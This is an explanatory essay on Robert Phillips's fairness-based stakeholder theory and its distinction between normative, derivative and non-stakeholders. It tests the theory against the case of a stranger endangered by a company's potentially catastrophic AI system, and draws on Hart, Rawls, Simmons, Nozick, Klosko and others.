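# Normative and Derivative Stakeholders in Fairness-Based Stakeholder Theory, and People Endangered by AI

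## What is stakeholder theory, and why does it need a test of who counts?

Stakeholder theory is the view in business ethics that managers should run a company with regard to every group that has a stake in it, including employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and local communities as well as shareholders. Robert Phillips, a business ethicist at the University of Virginia, has developed a version in which fairness gives a company special obligations to the people whose contributions it has accepted. On his account, managers must also consider anyone with the power to help or harm the company, but some people belong to neither group.

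Excluding people as stakeholders seems unremarkable when they live in a distant town where the company does no business. It is harder to accept when the company is building an AI system that its own leaders say could cause a catastrophe. A woman on another continent has never worked for the company, bought from it, lent it money or sold it anything. Nobody asked her whether she accepts the risk, and she cannot slow the project. If the system fails as the leaders fear, she may die. If Phillips's theory implies that she is not a stakeholder, that may be a reason to reject the theory, or it may mean only that what the company owes her comes from another part of morality.

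### Shareholders or stakeholders

Stakeholder theory addresses a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry puts as "In whose interests should firms be managed?" Zingales's *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later* dates the argument to at least the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle took the shareholder side and E. Merrick Dodd the stakeholder side in the *Harvard Law Review*. The most famous statement of the shareholder side came in 1970, when the economist Milton Friedman argued in a *New York Times Magazine* essay that the only social responsibility of a business is to make more profit.

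Phillips (2004), in *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory*, treats an argument from property rights, which Friedman popularised, as the best case for the shareholder view. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Shareholders own the firm, because they own its equity shares.
2. They want the value of those shares to be as high as possible.
3. A manager who pursues some other goal is therefore spending other people's money against their wishes, which is close to theft.

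Defenders of the shareholder view also make a utilitarian argument, that society as a whole ends up richer when each firm pursues its own gain. Phillips, in *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* (2003), points out that this argument and the one about theft are both moral arguments, because theft and the good of society are moral notions. These defenders therefore cannot dismiss stakeholder theory for bringing ethics into business.

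Phillips attacks the first premise. He argues that owning shares is not the same as owning the firm, which is an independent entity that nobody owns. People run churches, universities and nations without needing to work out who owns them, and he sees no reason a business should be different. The comparison is only partly convincing. Churches and universities do not normally issue shares that people can buy, sell and vote, and a defender of Friedman will say that this is the difference that matters. But Phillips's case for obligations of fairness does not depend on the firm having no owner. In a note to the 2003 book, he allows that a person can accept property rights, though weaker ones than the economists' version, and still accept obligations of fairness. He agrees that the firm owes shareholders a good deal because they contribute capital, but he denies that their claim automatically overrides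 everyone else's.

The shareholder view need not let managers endanger strangers, either. In *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited*, Marcoux (2011) discusses the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster, whom other writers often mistake for a stakeholder theorist. Marcoux reads Goodpaster's position as Friedman's theory plus some limits on the pursuit of profit, chiefly a limit on doing harm. Someone can accept a rule against harming outsiders without counting them among the people whose interests managers should advance.

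### Freeman's definition

The word "stakeholder" in this sense goes back at least to a 1963 internal memo at the Stanford Research Institute. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984) made it a standard term in management. On Freeman's definition, an organisation's stakeholders are all the people and groups of whom it is true that each "can affect or is affected by" its success in meeting its objectives.

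Freeman's definition covers anyone who meets either of its two tests. For the AI company, those who "can affect" the achievement of its objectives include regulators, rival laboratories, journalists, investors, and a criminal with the skill to steal the software. Those "affected by" it include employees, customers, and the woman on the other continent. She is a stakeholder because releasing the system is one of the company's objectives, the danger comes with the release, and being put in danger of death is a way of being affected. This holds even though the catastrophe is not itself an objective and may never happen. If the possible catastrophe is worldwide, everyone alive is a stakeholder.

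Later statements of the theory, some co-authored by Freeman, are narrower. *Stakeholder Theory*, by Phillips, Barney and colleagues, is the opening chapter of a 2019 handbook. It describes business as a set of relationships among groups that have a legitimate interest in the firm and "upon whom the firm depends to achieve its objectives". Customers, suppliers, employees, financiers, communities and managers fit that description, but the woman does not, because the company can reach all its objectives without her. The chapter concedes that the theory's boundaries "remain contentious". *A Critique of Stakeholder Theory*, a 2024 encyclopedia entry by Blattberg and Scudder, goes further and calls "stakeholder" an essentially contested concept, meaning one whose proper use people keep disputing even when they understand it well. Anyone who asks whether the endangered public are stakeholders therefore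 has to say which definition they are using.

### Three uses of the theory

Writers also use stakeholder theory to make different kinds of claims. *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (Donaldson and Preston, 1995) sorts these claims into three types, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The descriptive use of stakeholder theory is a claim about how companies behave. A researcher might report that managers at AI companies balance the demands of investors, engineers, large customers and government officials. Observation can confirm or refute this report, but the report doesn't show whether the managers are right to do it.

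The instrumental use of stakeholder theory is to predict that a firm will do better on ordinary measures, such as profit or growth, if its managers attend to stakeholders. It is judged by whether the prediction comes true. In the AI case, an adviser might tell the company to reassure a nervous public because public anger leads to regulation. That advice serves the company's interests, and it no longer applies once the public can't cause the company trouble.

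The normative use is a claim about what managers ought to do, whether or not it is profitable. On this use, stakeholders' interests matter in their own right. Donaldson and Preston considered this use the fundamental one and wrote that the theory's "ultimate justification" lies in its normative base.

They also thought that the three uses support one another, but Marcoux disagrees. He argues that even if considerate firms prosper, this does nothing to show that firms owe anybody consideration. He gives the example of a hungry man who crosses the street because his favourite restaurant is on the north side. The man acts just as he would if crossing brought him closer to God, but his hunger is no evidence that it does. Likewise, a manager who treats the public well for profit acts as if the company owed the public good treatment, but the profit does not show that it does. Marcoux seems right,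 at least about the step from what is profitable to what is owed. So we need a normative argument to decide whether the AI company owes the woman anything as a stakeholder.

### The missing test and the missing ground

In *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness*, Phillips (1997) argued that stakeholder theory lacked a coherent justification, a way to decide between stakeholders whose interests conflict, and a way to identify who the stakeholders are.

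Identification is the easiest of these to see. Stakeholder theorists wanted a word for the people to whom a company owes something that it does not owe to the rest of the world. An employee of twenty years, or the town that built the roads to the factory, seems to have a claim on this firm in particular, and a definition that covers all of humanity cannot distinguish them from anyone else. In the 2003 book Phillips writes, "If everyone is a stakeholder, then the term is empty and adds no value." Taken strictly, this is an overstatement, because "human being" also applies to everyone and moral philosophers still find it useful. A manager could coherently hold that the company owes some consideration to every person it affects.

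This gap matters when managers have to choose. Suppose the AI company's managers are deciding whether to delay a release by six months for more safety tests. An engineer whose pay depends on the launch wants to go ahead, and so does a customer who has built a product around the system. The woman on the other continent would be safer with the delay. All three are stakeholders on Freeman's definition, which gives no way to compare their claims. Her claim may well be the strongest because she could lose her life, but that judgment rests on the size of the harm. A general principle about endangering people would give the same result without calling her a stakeholder.

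Blattberg and Scudder report an objection to stakeholder theory, which they trace to Marcoux's earlier work. It holds that a company already pays its employees, delivers goods to its customers, pays its taxes and obeys the law, so any further obligation is unreasonable. Goodpaster raised a related difficulty, which he called the stakeholder paradox. It seems essential for managers to be guided by ethical values that go beyond strategy, yet it also seems illegitimate, because managers have a fiduciary duty to act on behalf of shareholders. To answer either, stakeholder theory has to explain where the extra obligation comes from. A list of the groups that a company affects does not explain this. Nor does the fact that those groups have interests, since everyone has interests.

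Marcoux objects that Donaldson and Preston give no substantive account of what makes an interest legitimate, or of what kind of consideration a legitimate interest deserves. He makes the same criticism of a 2002 article that Phillips wrote with Freeman. In that article, the theory's normative content comes down to the claim that managers ought to pay attention to key stakeholder relationships, which few people would deny and which settles very little.

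Phillips traces these gaps to a single source. Writers had left out the moral reason why a company owes its stakeholders anything, so they could not tell who the stakeholders were. Once the reason is given, the stakeholders are whoever it applies to. If it applies to some people more strongly than others, it also offers some help with conflicts between them. Phillips proposes a principle of fairness, under which accepting the benefits of other people's cooperation creates an obligation to them. The status of the woman in the AI case would then depend on whether the reason applies to her, and how badly the company might hurt her may turn out to be irrelevant.

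### Phillips and his texts

Phillips took his doctorate at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business in 1997. He later taught at several universities, including Richmond and York in Toronto, and returned to Darden in 2025 as Ruffin Professor of Business Ethics, according to his curriculum vitae. In the preface to his 2003 book, he dates its central idea to late autumn 1994, when he was a graduate student looking for a moral foundation for stakeholder theory. Consent was an obvious candidate, since a company might owe its stakeholders what it has at least tacitly agreed to give them. But he was stuck, because he found the philosopher A. John Simmons's criticism of tacit consent powerful. Simmons's book also discussed at length the principle of fair play in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, and Phillips adapted that principle to organisations.

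The 1997 article in *Business Ethics Quarterly* describes the three gaps and proposes fairness to fill them. It is the source of the principle.

In *The Environment as a Stakeholder?* (2000), Phillips and Joel Reichart apply the principle to a hard case. Another writer had used a broad definition to argue that the non-human environment is a stakeholder. They deny this, but argue that managers must still take the environment into account because people who are stakeholders care about it. They add that stakeholder theory has never claimed to be a complete ethics, so managers may have good reasons to protect the environment that have nothing to do with stakeholders. The endangered stranger raises a similar problem, but she is a person, which is a large difference.

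Two works followed in 2003. The article *Stakeholder Legitimacy*, again in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, separates two relationships that Freeman's "or" had combined: one based on a moral obligation to the stakeholder, and one based on the stakeholder's power to help or harm the organisation. Phillips calls the first kind of standing normative and the second derivative. He uses fairness to decide who has normative standing, but he holds that the distinction applies to any "normative core", meaning any moral foundation a stakeholder theorist might prefer. A reader who rejects the principle of fairness can therefore still keep the distinction. In the book *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, Phillips brings the whole position together and keeps a third category, the non-stakeholder, which he calls "vital". The 2004 article, in *Ivey Business Journal*, is a short version for managers.

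Phillips has continued to work on who counts as a stakeholder. His curriculum vitae lists work in progress on the boundaries of stakeholder theory and, with Freeman and another co-author, on three conditions for identifying stakeholders. The disputed cases he works through in his 2003 book are competitors, the media, social activists and the natural environment. None of these is a stranger whose life a company's product puts at risk, so the status of the woman in the AI case has to be inferred from the criteria he gives for the others.

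## How does accepting a benefit create an obligation of fairness?

Phillips borrowed his principle from political philosophers, who had used it to explain why people ought to obey the law. The traditional explanation was that citizens had agreed to obey, but few citizens have done so. The principle of fairness, which many writers call fair play, holds instead that a person who enjoys what others produce by working together and gives nothing back takes advantage of them, whether or not she promised to help.

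### From Hart to Rawls

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in a 1955 article, *Are There Any Natural Rights?* He argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have kept the rules when required have a right that others who benefited should keep them too. Hart called this "mutuality of restrictions" and held that the resulting obligation differs from one created by a promise. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of course notes, explains how such a duty can arise without anyone volunteering for it. The people who kept the rules gave up some of their freedom, and requiring the same of someone who benefited without doing so makes everyone's freedom equal again.

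On Hart's wording, a person only has to benefit to incur the obligation. Rawls changed this in a 1964 essay, which Simmons examines closely in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979). Rawls described a scheme of cooperation that is just, benefits everyone in it, and works only if all or nearly all of its members cooperate. Each member has to make some sacrifice, but someone who shirks can still share the gains as long as the rest cooperate. Rawls wrote that a person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do his part. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he required the acceptance to be voluntary. By then he had also concluded that the principle cannot explain why most citizens should obey the law.

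Simmons uses an example to show that a person can benefit without accepting the benefit. A mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that turns out to make him stronger and more intelligent. The man has certainly benefited, but it would be a misuse of the word "accept" to say that he accepted the benefit. If the doctor then demanded that he do his fair share to help around the laboratory, the man could reasonably refuse.

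Simmons also thought that Hart and Rawls had attached unnecessary conditions to the principle. A group can share its burdens fairly without any rules. The principle can also apply to a scheme that would still work if many people did not cooperate. Suppose a town bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water their lawns without affecting it. The ban is inefficient, but a resident who waters his lawn while his neighbours hold back still treats them unfairly. Simmons even doubted that the scheme has to be just. It seems that members of a criminal conspiracy can owe one another a fair share of the work, because each has made sacrifices that benefit the others.

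### Phillips's conditions

In a note to his 1997 article, Phillips acknowledges that his first treatment of Rawls relies heavily on Simmons's critique. His own wording contains none of the three conditions that Simmons questioned. It has these parts:

1. Persons or groups must "voluntarily accept the benefits" of the scheme. Because groups can accept benefits, a company can.
2. The scheme must be "mutually beneficial". Its participants have to gain from it, but it need not do any good to people outside it.
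3. It must require "sacrifice or contribution on the parts of the participants". They might put in work, money, materials or land.
4. There must be a "possibility of free-riding", meaning that someone could take the benefits without doing a share while the others do theirs.
5. Those who accept must then cooperate "in proportion to the benefits accepted".

The fourth condition makes the obligation depend on someone's being able to cheat, because a principle of fairness matters where a scheme can survive some people not contributing. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) explains this with the case of a country whose defence would collapse if a single citizen failed to contribute. Nobody there could enjoy the protection without helping to provide it, so there would be no free-riders for the principle to deal with.

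An AI company easily meets these conditions. It accepts work from its engineers, money from its investors and fees from its customers. They all benefit too, and each has to give something up. The company can also free-ride, for instance by accepting an engineer's work on nights and weekends during a crisis and dropping her from the team as soon as the crisis is over.

### A shared well

Suppose four households share a well. Upkeep costs $1,000 a year, and each household draws a quarter of the water and pays $250. Then a fifth household moves in, and each of the five now draws a fifth of the water. There is plenty for everyone, and upkeep costs no more than before.

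The newcomer has never signed anything or promised to pay. But she walks to the well and fills her containers, knowing that her neighbours maintain it, so she has voluntarily accepted the benefit. Her fifth of the upkeep is $200. If she pays it, the other households' bills also fall to $200 each. If she pays nothing, they go on paying $250 each, so they are no worse off than before she arrived. Her refusal is still unfair, because she uses the well for free while they pay for its upkeep.

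A newcomer who took only a tenth of the water would owe $100. Simmons argues that people should bear burdens in proportion to the benefits they receive.

The newcomer's share of the upkeep depends, though, on how people measure the benefit. Suppose that without the well, each of the four older households would spend $675 a year on delivered water, while the newcomer, who has a large rainwater tank, would spend only $300. The well then saves the five households a total of $3,000 a year before upkeep. The newcomer gets a tenth of that saving, so she would owe $100 for upkeep instead of $200. Phillips's phrase "in proportion to the benefits accepted" fits either calculation. Companies face the same difficulty, since an engineer's contribution looks very different measured by hours worked, by revenue, or by how hard it would be to replace her.

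### Nozick's loudspeakers

The best-known attack on the principle comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* retells his example. Your neighbours set up a public-address system to entertain the neighbourhood and assign each of the 365 residents, including you, one day to play records, read out the news and tell amusing stories. For 138 days other people take their turns, and you sometimes listen and enjoy it. Nozick asks whether you have to give up your day when your turn comes.

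Nozick denied that people can put you in their debt simply by doing you favours you never asked for, which he thought the principle of fairness would allow. According to Song (2012), in *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, he concluded that there is no principle of fairness and that such obligations arise only from consent.

Simmons replied that Nozick's neighbour has received a benefit, which is different from accepting one. To accept it, a person has to take it willingly and knowingly. She takes it willingly if she does not regard it as forced on her and does not think the burden of contributing outweighs it. She takes it knowingly if she understands that other people's cooperation produces it. Song (2023), in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, reduces the willingness condition to the question "Do you want this good at this price?"

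The distinction between receiving and accepting a benefit divides Nozick's listeners into two kinds. One man enjoys the odd song but would rather lose the broadcasts than spend a day running them. He has not accepted the benefit, so Nozick is right that he owes nothing. Another listener thinks the broadcasts are well worth a day of her time and knows that her neighbours make them. If she stays in bed when her turn comes, she is free-riding. So the example shows that receiving a benefit is not enough to create an obligation, but not that accepting one is never enough.

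The two listeners are hard to tell apart from outside because the broadcasts are a public good, which reaches everybody in the area whether they want it or not. By contrast, the newcomer has to fetch the well water, which leaves little doubt that she wants it. Most of what a company gets from its stakeholders is like the water, because the company seeks it out when it advertises for staff, applies for loans and orders supplies. Phillips uses Simmons's criteria for acceptance, which are much easier to apply to a company's dealings than to a citizen's relationship with the state.

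Richard Arneson objected to Simmons that people could avoid obligations by taking care not to know where their benefits come from. Song (2023) gives the example of a woman who suspects that her neighbours patrol the street at night and avoids reading the notices they leave on her door, for fear that she would then have to join in. Simmons answers that ignorance is no excuse when the person is to blame for it. A company that buys through several layers of subcontractors and makes a point of never asking who does the work would be in the same position as this woman.

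### Do benefits have to be accepted?

Song, who defends the acceptance condition, says that most philosophers now writing about fairness are sceptical of it. Garrett Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) contains a case that seems to count against it. Pollution from fishing boats threatens the catch in a lake, and every fisherman but one agrees to stop polluting and help keep the lake clean. The one who refuses says that he never chose these benefits, he is going on as he always has, and the others can find another lake if they don't want to benefit him. Cullity thinks he is acting unfairly, even though he has not accepted anything.

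Song replies that the fisherman seems unfair because we don't believe him. Any fisherman would want a cleaner lake and a better catch, so his refusal looks like an excuse for not paying. Song then offers a case in which the refusal is sincere. A village filters its poisoned drinking water through membranes made from cows' stomachs, and the villagers take turns at the slaughter. One villager is a vegetarian who would sincerely prefer to drink the poisoned water, but only filtered water is available. She benefits and does none of the work, yet she does not seem to be cheating anyone. Cullity makes an exception for people who raise a legitimate moral objection to a scheme, so Song next supposes that the vegetarian is not convinced that killing cows is wrong but cannot bear it. It still seems harsh to call her unfair. I think Song's explanation of the fisherman case is plausible, though it won't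 persuade a reader who finds the fisherman unfair even when he is sincere.

If Cullity is right, Phillips would have to replace "voluntarily accept" with something closer to "receive", and more people would have claims on companies. Suppose the farmers upstream of a factory agree to give up a pesticide, and the cleaner river saves the factory $50,000 a year in filtering. The managers never asked for this. On Phillips's wording, the farmers have a claim only if the company takes the benefit willingly and knowingly, and the company might deny that it does. On Cullity's view, the company can't escape the obligation merely because it never chose the benefit.

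George Klosko drops the acceptance condition for a different reason. He wants to explain why citizens must support things like national defence, which nobody can decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) lists the three conditions he puts in place of acceptance. The goods must be worth the effort required of recipients. They must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning goods that people need for a satisfactory life, such as public order. The scheme must also distribute benefits and burdens fairly.

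Phillips could adapt this to companies. A business cannot trade without courts and police, and it does not choose whether to have them. On a Klosko-style version, it would owe a fair return to everyone who keeps those institutions going, which means most citizens of the countries where it operates, whether or not it deals with them. This would add far more stakeholders than Cullity's change does, although it would still not cover the whole world.

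Simmons objects that Klosko's theory is not about fairness. In his view, its obligations come from a natural duty to help provide what people cannot do without, though Klosko never says so. People have natural duties regardless of what they have agreed to or accepted. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, answers that natural duty accounts leave out reciprocity, the requirement to make an appropriate return for what one has received. The dispute matters for Phillips because he wanted fairness to explain why a company owes some people more than it owes the rest of the world. If Klosko's obligations are really natural duties, a stakeholder theory built on them would have difficulty explaining this.

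Phillips therefore has good reason to keep the acceptance condition. Philosophers gave it up mainly because states supply goods that nobody can refuse, but companies can refuse most of what their stakeholders offer. Under either change, people would still need to have contributed something to have a claim.

### The direction of the obligation

The party that accepts a benefit owes the party whose contribution made it possible. At the well, the newcomer owes the $200 to the households that maintain it. The article and the 2003 book both place the obligation on whoever accepts the benefit. Phillips's doctoral dissertation, *Stakeholder Theory, Organizational Ethics and a Principle of Stakeholder Fairness* (1997), words this slightly differently, with obligations arising "among the participants" in the scheme. In most companies the two versions have much the same result, because nearly everyone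 involved both contributes and accepts benefits. The company accepts the engineer's work and she accepts its salary, so each has obligations to the other.

Receiving a benefit does not by itself give a person a claim under this principle. Suppose the five households also fill a free tank for travellers on the road. If they stop, the travellers may be disappointed, and there may be charitable reasons to start again, but the households have not treated them unfairly in this sense, because the travellers contributed nothing. A company's customers are in a different position because the company has accepted their money.

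Being harmed gives no claim under the principle of fairness either. Suppose a woman living downhill has her own spring, and the pumping at the well dries it up. She has lost all her water, which is far worse than being cheated out of $50 a year. Yet she has no claim against the households under the principle, because she has contributed nothing to the well and they have accepted nothing from her.

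Nearly everyone will think that the households still owe the woman downhill something. They ought to pump less or pay for her water. But they owe her this because they have harmed her, so the amount should depend on what she has lost, whereas a fair share of upkeep depends on what someone has gained. If the households had got hardly any use from the well, the newcomer would owe less because she had benefited less, but they would owe the woman downhill just as much.

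The woman on the other continent, whom the AI company endangers, is in the same position as the woman downhill, except that so far she has only been put at risk. However large that risk is, it is not a contribution that the company has accepted. Whatever the company owes her for endangering her must come from another source, such as a natural duty not to harm people.

Phillips could not help the woman by restoring Rawls's condition that the scheme must be just. That condition only determines whether the participants have obligations of fairness to one another. If the AI company failed it by risking strangers' lives, the engineers and investors would lose their claims under the principle, but the woman would still have none.

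### Discussion settles what is owed

The principle establishes that a company has obligations and to whom, but Phillips does not think it can establish what the company must do. In the 2003 book he says that the norms of the particular organisation and its stakeholders determine this, and that the proper test of those norms is discussion among all the parties to them.

The five households show why something like this is necessary. The principle implies that the newcomer owes her neighbours a return, but it doesn't settle whether she should pay $200 or $100, or whether she could service the pump instead. If the four older households bill her without consulting her, they may well choose the calculation that suits them. In a similar case from Klosko, neighbours trim the trees along a street and then tell a woman who benefits that she must paint the firehouse red. He argues that the demand is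 unfair even if painting is no more work than trimming, because the neighbours chose their own task and gave her no say in hers.

Phillips takes the idea of testing norms through discussion from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who criticised moral theories in which one person, thinking alone, works out what everybody should accept. In Habermas's "discourse ethics", a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve of it as a participant in a practical discussion. Phillips's test includes only the parties to the norm, whom the principle of fairness has already identified. If the AI company's managers met to decide how much testing to do before a release, Phillips's test would include the engineers and customers in the discussion. Habermas's wording seems to include the woman on the other continent too, since the decision affects whether she lives. Phillips can answer that he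 uses discussion only to fill in obligations that already exist, and that the company has no obligation of fairness to her. That answer is consistent, but it means that the part of his theory that sounds most open to her doesn't help her.

Discussion can also fail. Klosko cites evidence that people rate their own efforts too highly and tend to judge matters in their own favour. In his example, a parent who dislikes driving repays the other members of her carpool with a poem. She may sincerely think this is a fair return while they sincerely disagree. For a scheme that people are free to leave, Klosko recommends negotiation, with the option of walking away if it breaks down. For essential public goods, he recommends a democratic vote. A company's stakeholders usually have no vote, and usually not all of them can leave easily. If discussion fails, the managers, who are an interested party,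 generally decide.

### How fairness differs from consent

Accepting a benefit can create an obligation of fairness without consent, although Nozick thought that genuine cases of fairness are really cases of consent. In the simplest counterexample, the newcomer at the well fetches her water every morning while firmly resolved never to pay for it. She has not consented to pay, even tacitly, but she still owes her neighbours a share because she has willingly and knowingly taken what they provide.

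Song (2012) grants that acceptance and consent have much in common. Both must be free and informed, so someone who is forced or tricked neither accepts nor consents. But acceptance, unlike consent, involves no agreement. Klosko's example of a potluck supper, where every guest is supposed to bring a dish, involves both. Going to the supper is something like consenting to its terms, but what counts as a proper contribution depends on what the other guests bring. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (2018) also takes up the objection that the principle collapses into gratitude. A person can owe gratitude for one individual's favour, but obligations of fairness depend on a cooperative scheme and the burdens its members have taken on.

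The distinction matters in business because so many business relationships rest on contracts. If consent were the only source of obligations, critics who think a company has done enough once it has paid the agreed wage would have a strong case. Under the principle of fairness, the return has to be proportionate to the benefit accepted, and an agreed wage might not be. Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary works well beyond her contracted hours and saves a product that brings in millions. Her contracted salary may not be a proportionate return. A defender of the shareholder view will reply that she knew the terms when she signed, and that a bargain freely made is fair. The two sides disagree about what fairness requires, and Phillips's principle does not prove the shareholder side wrong.

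Phillips also had to distinguish his view from the integrative social contracts theory of Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, whose work he regards as exemplary. Their theory has two levels. The upper level is an imaginary contract that rational people would make about how economic life should work. The lower level consists of the actual norms of particular communities, such as companies or industries. These norms have authority because the members consent to them, and staying in the community can count as consent.

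Simmons had attacked this second kind of consent. An example of David Hume's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, makes the same point. Someone carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority merely by staying aboard, when the alternative is to leap into the ocean and die. An employee who cannot afford to resign is in a less desperate position, but her staying is weak evidence that she agrees with how the company behaves. Ronald Dworkin's objection to the imaginary contract was that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The principle of fairness avoids both difficulties because it depends on what the company has in fact accepted and from whom, which one can usually find out.

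But this advantage comes with weaker protection for outsiders. Donaldson and Dunfee also propose hypernorms, basic moral principles that override any community's norms, however firmly its members consent to them. A hypernorm against needlessly endangering life would cover the woman on the other continent as well as the engineer. Phillips's principle has no counterpart, because it creates obligations only when somebody has accepted a contribution.

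## What separates normative stakeholders, derivative stakeholders and non-stakeholders?

The principle of fairness identifies the people to whom a company owes a return for what they have contributed. But managers also have to pay attention to parties that have contributed nothing, such as a rival that can take their customers or a newspaper that can wreck their reputation. Phillips therefore needs a second way for a party to count as a stakeholder, and it must be narrow enough to exclude some people.

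### Two tests

The categories that Phillips sets out in his 2003 book amount to a procedure that a manager could follow for any party:

1. Has the company voluntarily accepted a contribution from this party? If so, the party is a normative stakeholder, and the company has an obligation of fairness to it.
2. If not, can the party significantly help or harm the company and its normative stakeholders? If so, it is a derivative stakeholder, and managers must take account of it.
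3. If the answer to both questions is no, the party is a non-stakeholder.

The contribution test depends on what has already happened between the company and the party, while the power test depends on what the party can do, whether or not it intends to. A friendly rival therefore passes the power test as easily as a hostile one.

Phillips keeps Freeman's "can affect" criterion, but only as a basis for derivative status. He drops "is affected by," so a company's conduct could severely harm a party that is neither a normative nor a derivative stakeholder.

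Without the word "significantly" in the power test, there would be hardly any non-stakeholders, because almost anyone can do a company some damage, if only by leaving a bad review. Phillips gives no threshold for what counts as significant. The result of the test can also depend on whether people are assessed singly or as a group. Suppose a paper mill employs 400 people beside a river. One household downstream can do little to it, but 3,000 households acting together might persuade the authorities to withdraw its water licence. If the households have never met, it isn't obvious which way a manager should assess them. The answer probably depends on how likely they are to act together, because the power test is meant to protect the normative stakeholders from what may actually happen.

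### Why the second status is derivative

According to *Stakeholder Legitimacy*, a party with power over the organisation gets its standing from the organisation's moral obligation to other people, its normative stakeholders. Suppose a man from the next valley threatens to poison the shared well. He has contributed nothing to the well, and the five households owe him nothing under the principle of fairness, but they owe it to one another to take his threat seriously. A household that knew of the threat and kept quiet would wrong its neighbours, not him.

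Managers therefore need not be friendly to derivative stakeholders. They may flatter a journalist, outbid a competitor or call the police about a saboteur, depending on what protects the people whose contributions the company has accepted.

The duty to pay attention is still a moral one. Suppose the mill's manager learns that a rival has a much cheaper process. She retires next year and her pension is safe, so she loses nothing by ignoring the news. But if she ignores it, she fails the workers and lenders who depend on the mill. Phillips's position therefore differs from the merely instrumental use of stakeholder theory, which could only predict that the mill will do badly.

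The derivation also limits how managers may respond. Suppose the rival offers the mill's best engineers higher pay. Losing them would hurt the mill, but the engineers would gain. The manager could protect the mill by secretly agreeing with the rival that neither will hire the other's staff, but this would hold down the pay of people to whom the mill has obligations of fairness. Phillips usually mentions the organisation and its normative stakeholders together, as if whatever threatens one threatens the other, but this offer threatens the mill and not the engineers. If managers attend to rivals for the sake of the normative stakeholders, the engineers' loss must count against the secret agreement.

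Phillips made the distinction harder to follow in his 2004 article by using the word "legitimate" in several ways. He first writes of "normative or legitimate stakeholders", treating the two words as synonyms and implying that derivative stakeholders are not legitimate. In the next paragraph he calls competitors legitimate stakeholders because they can affect the organisation, but denies that managers have any moral obligation to look after them. Later he distinguishes "normatively legitimate" from "derivatively legitimate" stakeholders, which is the clearest version and agrees with the 2003 article. Phillips means that managers have a legitimate reason to pay attention to a competitor, but in ordinary English a legitimate claim is a rightful one, so a reader could easily conclude that the competitor has a right to the organisation's help.

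*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) treats power, legitimacy and urgency as separate attributes that explain which parties get managers' attention. In this account, a party can have power without legitimacy. Phillips, by contrast, holds that power is enough to give a party derivative legitimacy, because the party could help or hurt people to whom the company has obligations.

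### Phillips's cases

The table applies the two tests to the parties that Phillips discusses, with the paper mill as the company.

| Party | Has the mill accepted a contribution? | Can the party significantly help or harm the mill? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, customers, suppliers, financiers | Yes: work, payments, timber, capital | Usually | Normative |
| Local community | Typically yes: roads, schools, land | Often | Normative |
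| Competitors | Usually not | Yes | Derivative |
| News media | No | Yes | Derivative |
| Social activists | No | Some can | Derivative if they have power or are proxies |
| Natural environment | No, on Phillips's account | Yes, but Phillips relies on the people who care about it | Derivative, through those people |

Employees, customers, suppliers and financiers are clearly normative stakeholders. On Phillips's account, the local community is one too, because the company has accepted something from it rather than simply because it is nearby. Suppose a town next to a mill has built the mill's access road and trained many of its workers. A village eight kilometres downwind, in another district, gets the smoke but has supplied no roads, workers or land, and none of its people buy from the mill. On this account the village is not a normative stakeholder, though it may suffer more from the mill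 than the town does.

Competitors usually pass only the power test, so managers should study them closely but need not consider their wellbeing. Phillips says only that most organisations have not accepted benefits from their competitors, which leaves room for exceptions. For example, two rival paper mills might split the cost of a railway siding that both use. Each then has an obligation of fairness to the other over the siding, although they still compete for customers.

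Phillips notes that an organisation may spend money managing its press coverage purely to advance its own goals, and he doesn't think it has to value the press for its own sake.

Phillips argues at greater length in the 2003 book that neither activists nor the natural environment have normative standing. He writes that "the stuff of reciprocity is absent" because the organisation has accepted no benefits from them and they have not voluntarily contributed to its cooperative scheme.

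This seems right about most activists, but perhaps not all. Suppose a campaign group tests the river and finds a leak that the mill's engineers had missed. The managers repair it and so avoid a large fine. They have willingly and knowingly used the group's work, which comes close to what Simmons means by accepting a benefit. Phillips can answer that the group was opposing the mill rather than taking part in its scheme. That answer is weaker if the managers ask for the test results every year and the group keeps supplying them. Activists as a class would still lack normative standing, but this group would have a fair case for it.

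Phillips's reasoning about the environment needs some interpretation. The mill benefits enormously from nature, since it could make no paper without trees and water, so he must be counting only benefits that come from someone's cooperation. The river does not restrain itself for the mill's sake or expect others to do their part, which leaves the mill with nobody to repay. This is why voluntary contribution matters to his argument.

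But requiring every contributor to act voluntarily would have a perverse result. Suppose the mill knowingly buys timber from a supplier that uses forced labour. The coercion would cancel the mill's obligation to the labourers. It makes more sense to require that contributors be able to cooperate and that they carry some of the burden. The labourers meet that requirement and the river does not.

Phillips and Reichart deny nature the stakeholder status that Mark Starik had claimed for it, but the river still matters to managers. It can flood the mill, and managers who didn't plan for that would fail the workers. The reasoning behind derivative status doesn't limit it to people, so one might call a river that is liable to flood a derivative stakeholder. The label would add little, because managers have the same duty to prepare for a flood either way. Stakeholders' concern for the river adds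 more, because it gives managers a reason to protect the river as well as to prepare for its floods.

### Stakeholder proxies

In his 2003 book, Phillips describes two ways activists can have derivative standing. They may be powerful enough to affect the organisation and its normative stakeholders, for instance by leading a boycott. Or they may have standing because some of the organisation's normative stakeholders care about their cause, in which case Phillips calls them "stakeholder proxies".

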